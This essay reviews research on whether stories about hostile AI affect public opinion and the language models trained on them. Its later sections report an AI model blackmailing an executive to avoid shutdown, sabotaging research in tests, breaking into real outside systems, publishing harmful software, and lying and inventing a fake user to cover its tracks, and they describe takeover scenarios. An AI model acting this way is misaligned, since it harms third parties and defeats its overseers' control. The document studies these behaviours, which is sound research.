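Young and Carpenter tested the influence of films more directly in an experiment published in 2018. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and franchises they had seen from a list of hits, several of which featured killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons and half answered afterwards, so anyone in the first group who had seen *The Terminator* had just been reminded of it. Young and Carpenter also compared the "killer robots" wording with the neutral one.

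Neither the reminder nor the wording had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. The wording result may not independently confirm the 2013 poll. The respondents could well be the same people, since both samples numbered 1,000 and Good Authority mentions an "earlier exploratory analysis".

The exception was people who had seen a great many science-fiction films. They were more opposed to autonomous weapons, but this is only a correlation, like the results of the viewing surveys. Their opposition was stronger still if they had answered the film questions first. This is better evidence because the order of the questions was random. For these viewers, thinking about the films seems to have strengthened their opposition.

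The reliability of this result depends on how many such viewers the study included. If they made up a tenth of the sample, each half would have had about 50 of them, too few for a difference of less than roughly 20 points to count as statistically significant. Significant results from small groups also often exaggerate the size of the effect. It would be good to repeat the study with a few thousand science-fiction fans.

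Few people mentioned science fiction when explaining why they opposed the weapons. Young and Carpenter thought this might be because there were few fans. They concluded that legitimate fears about the weapons drive opinion more than the campaigners' language does.

### What the null result can rule out

An experiment of this size would often miss a moderate effect, so "no significant effect" does not mean "no effect". Suppose 55% of one half oppose the weapons. With 500 people in each half, the standard error of the difference between the halves is the square root of 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 500, or about 3.1 percentage points. Researchers would call the observed difference significant only if it were nearly twice that, or about 6 points. Luck can push the observed difference above or below the true one, so larger effects are more likely to be detected, but not certain to be.

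| True difference in opposition | Chance that the experiment detects it |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 16% |
| 5 points | 36% |
| 7 points | 60% |
| 9 points | 82% |
| 12 points | 97% |

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and this experiment has that chance only if the effect is about 9 percentage points or larger. If a reminder of robot films raised opposition by 5 points, equivalent to more than twelve million American adults, the experiment would miss the effect nearly two times out of three.

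The result does rule out the stronger claim by critics of the campaign, that the words "killer robots" produced most of the gap between opposition to the weapons and support for them. In the 2013 poll, that gap was about 30 percentage points. If the words had produced most of it, people who read "fully autonomous weapons" would have been far less hostile, and a group of 500 would have been large enough to show the difference.

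The priming result is stronger evidence about the effect of being reminded of films than about the effect of having seen them. The people who answered the film questions last had seen the same films as those who answered them first, and nobody in the experiment had grown up without robot films. Those who answered last had also just read about machines that kill without human orders, so some of them must have thought of the Terminator without being reminded.

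### What people expect the weapon to do

*Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), a later experiment published in *Security Studies*, examined what people believe about these weapons. It describes a United Nations force fighting Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force's commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a drone with a human pilot or one that picks its own targets. The researchers asked 999 Americans which they would prefer.

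Only 7% of people chose the autonomous drone over the human-piloted one when they knew nothing about the accuracy of either. Other groups were also told how often each drone had mistaken civilians for insurgents. When the two were equally accurate, about 13% chose the autonomous drone, a figure calculated from the published odds. When it made slightly fewer mistakes, about 60% preferred it. When it was much more accurate, support was only a few points higher, so roughly a third of that group still wanted the human pilot even though more civilians would die.

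In a separate survey for *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 300 people guessed how likely each drone was to hit the wrong target, averaging 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. This difference in perceived risk explains much of the opposition to the autonomous drone, though people who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the piloted one. Telling people that officers would be accountable for unlawful deaths made no difference.

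These attitudes change a lot when people are given information about errors. The paper suggests that "robocalyptic" stories in popular culture may have added to people's distrust of the machines. That is reasonable, since people must have got the figure of 55% from somewhere, but the experiment did not test it. News reports about software failures, or experience with unreliable devices, would explain the distrust equally well.

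These answers also show little sign of the uprising narrative. People who chose the piloted drone mostly said that a person would be better at recognising civilians. One worried about a drone performing "unexpected actions", which could mean rebellion or a bug. A single sentence about accuracy was enough to persuade half the sample, so most of those people probably weren't expecting the drone to turn on its owners.

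### Showing people the Terminator

Only one of these experiments showed people hostile machines from films. For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. All of them read a short definition of AI. Some also read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, others read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", some read both statements, and some read neither.

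The researchers also varied the pictures. One group saw Skynet's logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the robot villain of an *Avengers* film. Another saw friendly-looking real robots, a third saw Amazon's Echo Dot speaker and the Siri logo, and a fourth saw no pictures. Everyone then said how far they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and the researchers combined their answers into a score from 0 (most opposed) to 4 (most supportive).

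The pictures had no significant effect by themselves. The text had a small effect, with an average score of 2.59 after the hopeful statement and 2.41 after the frightening one. Neither was clearly different from the average of 2.50 among people who read no statement.

Pictures and text did have some effect in combination. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains beside the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the Siri and Echo pictures beside the hopeful statement. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people need the text to interpret a picture of Ultron. That would help campaigners with good arguments and poor pictures, but the gap of about half a point is between the two most extreme of sixteen combinations, each seen by only about 120 people. Even the group with the lowest support slightly favored AI, since the middle of the scale is 2.

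A still picture is also a poor substitute for a film because it has no plot, and viewers look at it for a few seconds without caring what happens to anybody. HAL's red light is frightening in *2001* because the audience has watched HAL read the astronauts' lips. Someone who saw only a picture of the light in a survey would not have that reason to fear it.

### Plain warnings work better than human-like words

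Several newer experiments have used argument instead of images. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), Americans answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. The researchers excluded those who failed a reading test, which left 815 people.

Most participants read neutral explanations of chatbots or of the systems that recommend films and products. Half of these readers got versions with human-like wording, such as the statement that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The others got the same explanations with that wording replaced, in this case by "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group of 97 read articles about the catastrophic dangers of AI.

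The human-like wording made little or no difference to people's views, including their views on whether humans might lose control of AI. This matters for fiction because stories nearly always give machines a mind. If describing a machine as though it thinks were enough to make people fear it, the results should have shown some sign of that. However, Hou and colleagues point out that years of exposure to such language might affect people even though a single session did not.

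The warnings did lower people's opinion of AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues measure the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the answers are if opinions changed than if they did not. It was about 147,000 for this question and 37 for confidence in safety testing. Both are strong evidence, but the questions about testing were different before and after the reading, so some of that change could come from the questions. The question about society was the same both times.

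The answers about losing control of AI were inconclusive, even after participants had read several pages on catastrophe. Those questions had also changed between the two surveys, and the sample of 97 people was small. Still, the reading clearly lowered participants' opinion of AI and may not have led them to believe the uprising narrative, so it would be a mistake to treat the two as the same.

### An evening at Harvard

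A live audience seemed to shift its views further. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, then talked for about 35 with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions at the end.

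Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people surveyed both before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, assuming that companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The change was smaller than it sounds, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 chose a higher range the second time, and 6 chose a lower one.

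How much people already knew about the subject made a large difference:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Unchanged | Estimate fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The experts' initial estimates were not noticeably higher, so they still had room to raise them. They had probably heard the arguments before and made up their minds about them. The 20% whose estimates fell were two people.

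The survey had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of Soares's argument from the effect of sitting in a room full of worried people or guessing what the organisers hoped to hear. Everyone there had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and the matched results leave out about half the audience of 180. The speaker was also one of the two people who reported the findings. The results show that newcomers who are willing to listen can change their answers considerably after an hour of argument, but not how many members of the public would be willing to listen, or whether the 29 still felt the same way a week later.

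### Whether one fear crowds out another

Some critics have a different complaint, that warnings of a machine takeover or extinction distract people from the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions and misinformation, whether or not the warnings convince anyone. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and some British. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

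The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less worried about present harms, which everyone considered more likely. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also thought AI was slightly more capable of causing present harms.

Only the second experiment gives the critics any support. After reading about extinction, people expected present harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This result fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They asked again in the third and largest experiment and found no such drop.

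People can apparently worry about two things at once. Front-page space and government research money are more limited, and an experiment on individuals can't test whether one concern displaces another there. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's results and considers the wider dispute unsettled.

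In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings about immediate harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, mobilise the public better than warnings about extinction. This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi, because a message can raise someone's estimate of catastrophic risk without giving them a reason to call their representative.

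### A story is not an argument, and one story is not a lifetime

The warnings in these experiments were news, explanation or debate that told people AI was dangerous and often gave reasons. A story makes no such claim, which may be an advantage. Readers of an article about rogue AI can look for flaws in the reasoning, while readers of "With Folded Hands" are wondering how Sledge will escape. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) argues that fiction is memorable and discourages people from arguing back.

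Jones and Paris also found that fiction can change political attitudes. In three experiments, dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Contrary to what most commentators would have predicted, the stories did not reduce people's trust in politics or their sense that they could influence it. None of the experiments measured attitudes to AI. But the results are a reason not to assume that fiction is harmless because a picture of Ultron was, and not to guess a story's effect from its plot. By analogy, a story about a murderous station computer might make people considerably more willing to destroy an AI system without making them more afraid of AI.

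The other difficulty is that every experiment here measured the effect of one more exposure on people who had already had many. Most Americans have seen at least one well-known film about AI. If the first one, seen at twelve, had nearly all the effect, then a reminder at forty would do nothing, and Young and Carpenter would have found no effect of priming even if films had shaped everybody's opinion. There is a hint of this in the Harvard audience, where the people who knew the arguments best changed their views least. Theories of how fiction affects politics also usually describe a slow process. Young and Carpenter mention one in which stories work as "synthetic experiences" that gradually train people to think in certain ways.

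A single exposure can also mislead in the other direction. Hou and colleagues asked their questions straight after the reading, and the Harvard survey ended with the event. Effects like these may fade within days. The effects of fiction may instead grow. Jones and Paris cite a 2007 study by Appel and Richter that, according to its title, found that the persuasive effects of stories increase over time. Experiments on stories should therefore question participants again some weeks later.

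No published experiment seems to have shown people a film or story about hostile robots, on a space station or anywhere else, and then compared their views on AI risk with those of a control group. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. One group could read about a station whose computer cuts off the air, a second could read the same story with a human saboteur instead, and a third could read about a quiet week on the station. Comparing the first two groups would show what the hostile machine adds to an ordinary frightening story, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of the fright alone. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of 3 points, researchers would need about 4,300 people in each group. That is more than Young and Carpenter had in total, but fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across their three experiments.

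## What the stories do to AI models trained on them

To test how writing about AI affects language models, researchers train several copies of the same model on text that differs only in its content about AI, then compare how the copies behave. They can't run a comparable experiment on people because they can't control everything people read while growing up.

After pretraining on many stories in which a crew decides to switch off the ship's computer, a language model will tend to predict that the computer fights back. Developers turn such a model into a chatbot through further training, called post-training, which teaches it to play a helpful assistant. In situations that post-training didn't cover, the model may behave as AIs usually do in the text it learned from.

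Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, because text about AI misbehaving would help make AI misbehave. The text could also be nonfiction, since models learn from news reports, essays and research papers about how an AI might deceive its makers.

### The same model with different reading

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained small models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed. For two more, they added to the ordinary text about 1% of extra documents in which an AI faces a tempting choice. The AI behaves badly in one model's extra documents and well in the other's.

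The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. Articles and podcasts about AI safety were the source of 2,671 questions, and the extra documents dealt with the same situations as these. The other questions came from a textbook, and none of the extra documents were matched to them.

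On the article questions, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad answer 45% of the time. Bad examples raised this to 51%, good examples lowered it to 9%, and removing most text about AI lowered it to 31%. On the textbook questions, good examples lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, but bad examples made no difference.

A model that guesses at random picks the bad answer half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% is only a move from near chance to chance. The model trained on ordinary text was also the most likely to choose an answer by its position. This pushes its score towards 50%, because the researchers asked every question with the answers in both orders. Some of the gap between 45% and 31% may therefore come from this habit rather than from AI villains in the training text.

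Tice and colleagues also trained versions that got the extra documents only near the end, and gave every model the same post-training. These are the rates of bad answers on the article questions:

| Change to the text | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad examples in roughly the last tenth | 67% | 45% |
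| Bad examples at the very end | 74% | 46% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Good examples in roughly the last tenth | 6% | 24% |
| Good examples at the very end | 1% | 15% |

The 67% and 74% figures are well above chance and are the clearest evidence that text about misbehaving AI can teach a model to prefer the bad answer. After post-training, the benefit of good examples was smaller but still present, while the harm from bad examples remained only when the model saw them late. The model that saw bad examples throughout ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target, though they admit they can't fully explain the pattern.

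When the researchers trained the finished models further on subtly harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, even the one trained on good examples. Choosing an answer in a quiz is also very different from taking an action.

A follow-up with a more capable model was discouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) gave some of the same documents to a model about the size of the company's o4-mini, then trained it to reason about mathematics and code. The model got no safety training, which could have hidden the documents' effect. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, good examples still led to better answers than bad ones, but by a smaller margin. On most tests of conversation, it hardly mattered whether the model had been given the good or bad examples, and neither set made a significant difference on average when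 the model had to carry out tasks by itself.

One of the exceptions was a test of whether the model would blackmail someone. The model with good examples did better on it than the model with bad examples, which did no worse than a model with neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped simply by drawing attention to alignment, whatever the AI in them did.

### How much of the text was fiction

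Only two of the six kinds of document in these experiments were fiction: passages from science-fiction thrillers and summaries of films. The others were research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and textbook chapters. Tice and colleagues don't report how much of the text belonged to each kind.

In one thriller passage, an AI named Nysa notices that her examiners are looking for dangerous abilities and secretly gives less capable answers. One film summary is about Lumen, an AI that designs its own successors and takes care to give them good values. The other kinds of document are also fictional, including news articles about laboratories that don't exist. They average about 740 tokens, roughly the length of a short newspaper article, and are almost entirely about what the AI decided and why.

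The same researchers also tried training models on stories. One collection had 5,219 old novels with a kindly AI added, averaging about 169,000 tokens each. Huckleberry Finn, for instance, has a steadfast AI companion. A second collection had 28,872 shorter stories about a virtuous being whose name was a special symbol. Models trained on either collection did much worse than those trained on the short documents. One version did better than the model trained on ordinary text, but the researchers had also removed most text about AI from its training data, which helps by itself.

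They offer two explanations. The short documents resembled the test questions, and the novels were mostly scenery, plot and other characters. In an online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, a commenter also guessed that much of the main result came from this resemblance. The results on the textbook questions are some evidence against that, because good examples helped there even though no documents matched those questions. But the same language model wrote both sets of questions in much the same style.

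The experiment that removed text about AI doesn't isolate the effect of fiction either. The filter deleted any page that mentioned HAL 9000, Skynet or OpenAI, and many pages that contained both a word like "robot" and a word like "dangerous". It removed more than 9% of the pretraining text, including an article about a public meeting on military ethics. The model may have behaved better because the filter removed stories like *The Terminator* or because it removed many essays about AI risk.

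### An AI that reads the office email

The best-known case of a real AI acting like a fictional one comes from a test in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the test, a model plays Alex, an AI that handles email at an invented company and has been told to serve American interests. Alex learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle Johnson is having an affair, and that he will shut Alex down at 5 p.m. and replace it with a system that has different goals.

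In a test where Claude Opus 4 played Alex, a company's email agent, it blackmailed Kyle, an executive who planned to shut it down, in 96% of runs. The scenario closely resembles *2001*, although Alex learns of the plan by reading email, while HAL learns that the astronauts may disconnect it by reading their lips.

Anthropic designed the scenario so that only blackmail looked likely to work. Employees had already tried to change Kyle's mind, nobody could reach the chief executive, and the people next in line for Kyle's job agreed with him. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model misbehaved. At the time, they knew of no model misbehaving this way outside tests.

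Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for this sort of behaviour in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded it when training Claude to be helpful and harmless. Claude might have picked it up from the rest of its post-training, which was meant to make it more capable. Or the safety training might have had a gap, where Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. The researchers think the gap was largely responsible, because nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, while the test required it to act by itself.

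Safety training seems to have improved the Claude character more than the underlying model, which can also play other characters. In a scene where an AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was named Claude, though it misbehaved fairly often even as Claude. This may also help explain the blackmail, which happened in a different scene where the AI was named Alex.

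### Giving Claude better stories

If Claude was relying on its picture of how AIs behave, Anthropic could try to change that picture. Kutasov and colleagues had a model write stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. They then trained a model on 14 million tokens of these stories, about as much text as a hundred novels. The trained model misbehaved significantly less in the tests, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail or the other things tested.

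The largest published improvement came from training on a large mixture of documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. (The 65% is for an experimental model, so it doesn't match the 96% for Opus 4.) This drop can't be attributed to the stories alone. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test.

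Many of those 12,000 stories are about ordinary difficult conversations. They describe what the AI thinks as it sets a boundary, deals with self-criticism or stays calm. Kutasov and colleagues think this helps, but they say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

Anthropic's stories worked and those used by Tice and colleagues failed, which is odd because neither set was written to match the test. The Claude models are much more capable, and Tice and colleagues suspected that their own were too small to apply the lesson of a gentle story to a dangerous situation. Anthropic's stories also explain the AI's reasons at length, while a story about an AI companion on Huckleberry Finn's raft may offer few chances to do so.

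The AI's reasons also mattered in Anthropic's other experiments. Training Claude on thousands of scenes in which an AI declined to do wrong only cut misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the AI in those scenes also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of these scenes it fell to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advises a person who has an ethical problem. Claude is not the hero of these conversations and faces no temptation itself.

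### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail?

These experiments show that adding stories to a model's training can improve its behaviour, but not that science fiction caused the bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues write only that Claude "most likely learned" its expectations about AIs from science fiction. They did not train a model without science fiction to see whether the blackmail stopped.

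Much of the press coverage was less careful. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) opens by saying that Anthropic had "traced" the behaviour to science fiction, and acknowledges near the end that this explanation may not be complete. Leistner, in *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*, quotes the company's post, which starts with "We believe" and attributes the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil", a category that could include much besides stories. Felton (2026) conveys the uncertainty in the headline *Anthropic Thinks Their Chatbot Chooses Evil* by using the word "Thinks".

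The headlines credit the claim to Anthropic, and it is reasonable, though there are several reasons to doubt it. A model trained on thousands of stories about cornered computers has surely learned something about how they behave, and the late bad examples in Tice and colleagues' experiment show that such lessons can persist.

The success of training on the good stories is weak evidence about what caused Claude to turn to blackmail. Training on conversations about other people's ethical problems also worked, and no one thinks a shortage of those conversations caused the blackmail.

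Kutasov and colleagues also argue that post-training didn't cause the misbehaviour, because their experimental models misbehaved less and less as they received more post-training. But the experiment used only the parts of post-training that target harmlessness, so it can't rule out their second explanation, that Claude picked up the behaviour while training for something else.

Other companies' models varied widely in the original test. Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle as often as Claude Opus 4 did, but GPT-4o did so only 15% of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick not at all until the researchers added to its instructions. These models presumably learned from much of the same web text, including stories about HAL and Skynet. Science fiction might explain how they got the idea of blackmail, but something else has to explain why their rates of blackmail differed.

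The scene may also prompt blackmail because its plot is familiar. A married executive is hours away from destroying a character when his secret turns up in that character's inbox. A model that had never seen a story about AI could have learned from crime novels that blackmail comes next.

Kutasov and colleagues believe that Claude treats the scene as the start of a dramatic story. But when Anthropic asked Claude to decide whether it was in a test or a real deployment, it misbehaved more when it said the situation was real. This makes it harder to accept that Claude was only playing a part. It doesn't refute their explanation, though, because characters in stories also think their situation is real, and a model that suspects a test may behave better.

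A better experiment would remove science fiction from the training text, leave in everything else about AI, and train a second model with an equal amount of other fiction removed. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train, so the experiment is affordable at their scale. But models that small can't do the independent work that the blackmail test is meant to examine, and a larger model would cost far more.

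### What writers can take from this

This evidence gives novelists little reason to avoid writing about murderous computers. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, removing text about AI helped much less than adding examples of good behaviour. Those examples often show the AI considering the bad choice before rejecting it, so it doesn't seem necessary to keep the idea out of the training data. The bad examples that did lasting harm were concentrated at the end of pretraining, and the developer decides what text to use at that stage.

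A single book is also a very small part of a model's training data. The extra documents included throughout pretraining came to 5.5 billion tokens, about as much text as forty thousand novels. No experiment has measured the effect of one novel or film, and there is no evidence that *2001* or *System Shock* made any model worse.

Writers who want to improve AI by writing about good robots may be disappointed too. Tice and colleagues tried some stories from Hyperstition, a project that produces fiction for this purpose. In *Special Persona Training*, a progress report on the project, the writer is "a bit more pessimistic" about fiction as an efficient way to give an AI character, and suspects that the stories are too repetitive for people to enjoy but not repetitive enough to train a model well. Developers can also produce their own stories. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 for a billion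 tokens of documents. At that price, the 14 million tokens in Anthropic's first experiment would have cost $7.

Novels by human writers might have one advantage over documents that developers fabricate for training. If people have read a novel, the web will contain reviews, arguments and sequels that developers don't have to fake. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a short essay from 2026, raises the worry that a very capable model will recognise fabricated documents because nothing else in its training text refers to them, and will come to distrust the people who made them. This is speculative, and it applies better to fake news articles than to stories that are plainly fiction.

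## Do the stories mislead?

Critics have complained for years that stories about hostile machines give people a false picture of AI, but they disagree about which part is false. Some think the stories make people fear robots when they should worry about biased software and surveillance. Others think an AI takeover is a real danger, but that films make it look too much like a war people could win.

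### Bodies, extremes and drama

*Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) criticizes popular stories in the English-speaking West for usually giving AI a human-like body and showing it bringing either paradise or disaster. The Royal Society, Britain's science academy, produced the report with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge after four workshops with more than 150 experts.

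Writers do this for several reasons. People consider themselves the most intelligent animals, so they imagine other intelligent beings as human. Fictional machines often do human jobs, and films need parts for actors. Studios also like films that resemble earlier successes, and a world where nothing goes wrong makes a dull plot.

The Royal Society thinks these habits do damage. False fears could lead governments to regulate the wrong things, and could draw attention away from biased decisions or lost privacy, which are harder to turn into a gripping story. Its evidence is mostly expert discussion and comparison with earlier technologies, such as nuclear power. Images of mushroom clouds influenced the debate about reactors, but some people at the workshops thought the fear had partly helped, because it made the industry take safety seriously. The experiments on extinction headlines gave little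 support to the idea that fear of one risk reduces concern about others.

Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, argues that writers start with the need for drama and invent an AI that suits it. On her reading, a robot longing to be human may stand for people without equal rights, and HAL for an organisation that blames human error because it can't admit its own flaws. She objects only when people treat such stories as forecasts, because the stories then obscure both the fact that "machines do not have intentions" and the companies and governments that use AI to score, nudge and watch people.

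One of Hermann's examples is a little awkward for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which helped make it. *Ghost in the Machine* (2019) is a science documentary in which a child actor plays an AI trying to get out of a laboratory. Hermann credits the film to Beth Singler, whom the Centre lists as a co-author of the 2018 report.

Parts of this argument are now out of date, though the point about human-like bodies has held up better. In 2018 the Royal Society thought that much of what the stories depicted was either a tiny part of AI research or "decades if not centuries" away. In 2021 Hermann contrasted HAL with AlphaGo, a program that only played Go. Real systems now hold conversations and work unattended for a day at a time, as HAL does.

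Newer critics have turned from robots to the idea of a rogue mind. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, writes that such metaphors misdirect public concern and derail policy. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), trace today's debates to the 1990s and the novelist Vernor Vinge, and call it a scandal that his vision still shapes them. But an idea that starts in fiction can still be right. Tsiolkovsky described orbiting greenhouses in a story he finished in 1920, and engineers later grew plants in orbit.

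### Invented events as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is among the people most worried about AI, wrote one of the best-known attacks on using science fiction to think about it. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he says that when he brings up advanced AI, the first reply is usually about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He argues that people treat these stories more like history than prophecy, as if the nuclear war in *The Terminator* had happened on some other planet and might happen again here.

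Yudkowsky admits that he has treated fiction as evidence himself. Somebody once argued that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much smarter, and cited a character in a Vinge novel who had such a link and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing as if the events in the novel had happened.

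His main objection is that every detail in a story is another chance to be wrong. A forecaster can say "I don't know" or spread the chances over several outcomes, but a novelist has to pick one and fill in the details. Suppose people are certain to lose control of a powerful AI some day, and five details of the usual story each have an even chance of being part of it: a robot body, hatred of people, an army of machines, warnings that everyone misreads, and a place nobody can leave. If the details are independent, the chance that all five occur together is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

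It is a mistake to dismiss the danger because the story is silly. By the same calculation, the story in this example is 97% likely to be wrong, even though people lose control of the AI every time.

Yudkowsky also thinks *The Matrix* makes people picture robot armies and ask who would win. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pointed out that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, though this may be much more likely than heroes beating back robot warriors. Yudkowsky and Hermann both tell people not to reason from films, but he thinks the films hide a worse takeover, and she thinks ordinary misuse.

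His logical argument is stronger than his psychological one. He suggests that if glimpsing one word can change people's estimates of probability, a two-hour film must do far more. When Young and Carpenter reminded people of killer-robot films, the reminder had no significant effect on the sample as a whole, though they didn't test the effect of seeing such a film for the first time.

### What is left without the robots

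A defender of the stories can accept most of this. Without the robots and the grudges, the stories are still about a capable system that the people responsible for it can no longer correct or switch off. That problem doesn't depend on what the machine looks like. The Royal Society's own report lends this reply some support, since an analysis of film subtitles presented at its first workshop found that control, or the loss of it, kept recurring in films about AI.

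Paul Christiano, who helped invent the main method of training AI from human feedback, described the same problem in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and make the important decisions on Earth. A person who wanted to stop them would have as much chance as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. The definition doesn't mention robots or require the systems to dislike anyone.

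According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano said an AI resisting control could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. He doesn't expect this to look like a siege either. An ordinary person might be unable to tell whether the trouble came from AI or from a government or company abusing it. The closest story is perhaps *Robot Nemesis*, with its forged order to the fleet.

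The reply has a weakness, though, because a story can identify a real problem and still teach people the wrong remedy. Bowman disconnects HAL by pulling out its memory units, and the hacker in *System Shock* beats SHODAN by reaching the right computers. Audiences who have learned to expect an off switch may not ask what they would do if there were thousands of computers and their own hospital depended on them. The planners in Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* do ask this, which is one reason the novel has aged well.

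### Four break-ins during tests

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its Claude models got into the computer systems of real outside organisations. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of information on a practice target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. The cases involved four models and seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

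The models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. An internal research model decided it was on a copy of the entire internet, and stopped when it realised this was false. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It published harmful software where strangers could install it, while repeatedly writing that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said the systems were real in about 1% of its steps.

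The researchers then replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model's output more often acknowledged this, but the model continued about as often as before. When told explicitly that a system was live on the public internet, it did not take its original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

They also tried reminding Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task. How well this worked depended on how many turns, or rounds of thinking and acting, the model had taken since the reminder:

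| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic found no attempt in these four cases to hide evidence or avoid oversight, and no goal beyond the exercise. It called the behaviour reckless. It also called it biased, because the models tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. This is Anthropic's account of its own products, and the company has also asked METR, an independent research organisation, to investigate.

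A separate case looks worse. Anthropic (2026) notes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that the UK AI Security Institute had reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a test that deliberately allowed internet access. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports Christiano's description of a test by the same institute in which a Claude model lied to a software maintainer, tried to cover its tracks and invented another user to support its story. The lack of concealment in Anthropic's four cases is therefore not a general rule.

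### Body and motive

The stories differ most clearly from the record in giving the AI a robot body. None of these models had a body, and none needed one to do damage. This criticism applies to *R.U.R.* and *The Terminator* but barely to HAL or SHODAN, which are computers that use whatever equipment they can reach. Station stories match the record better than most, because a station already has a computer connected to everything.

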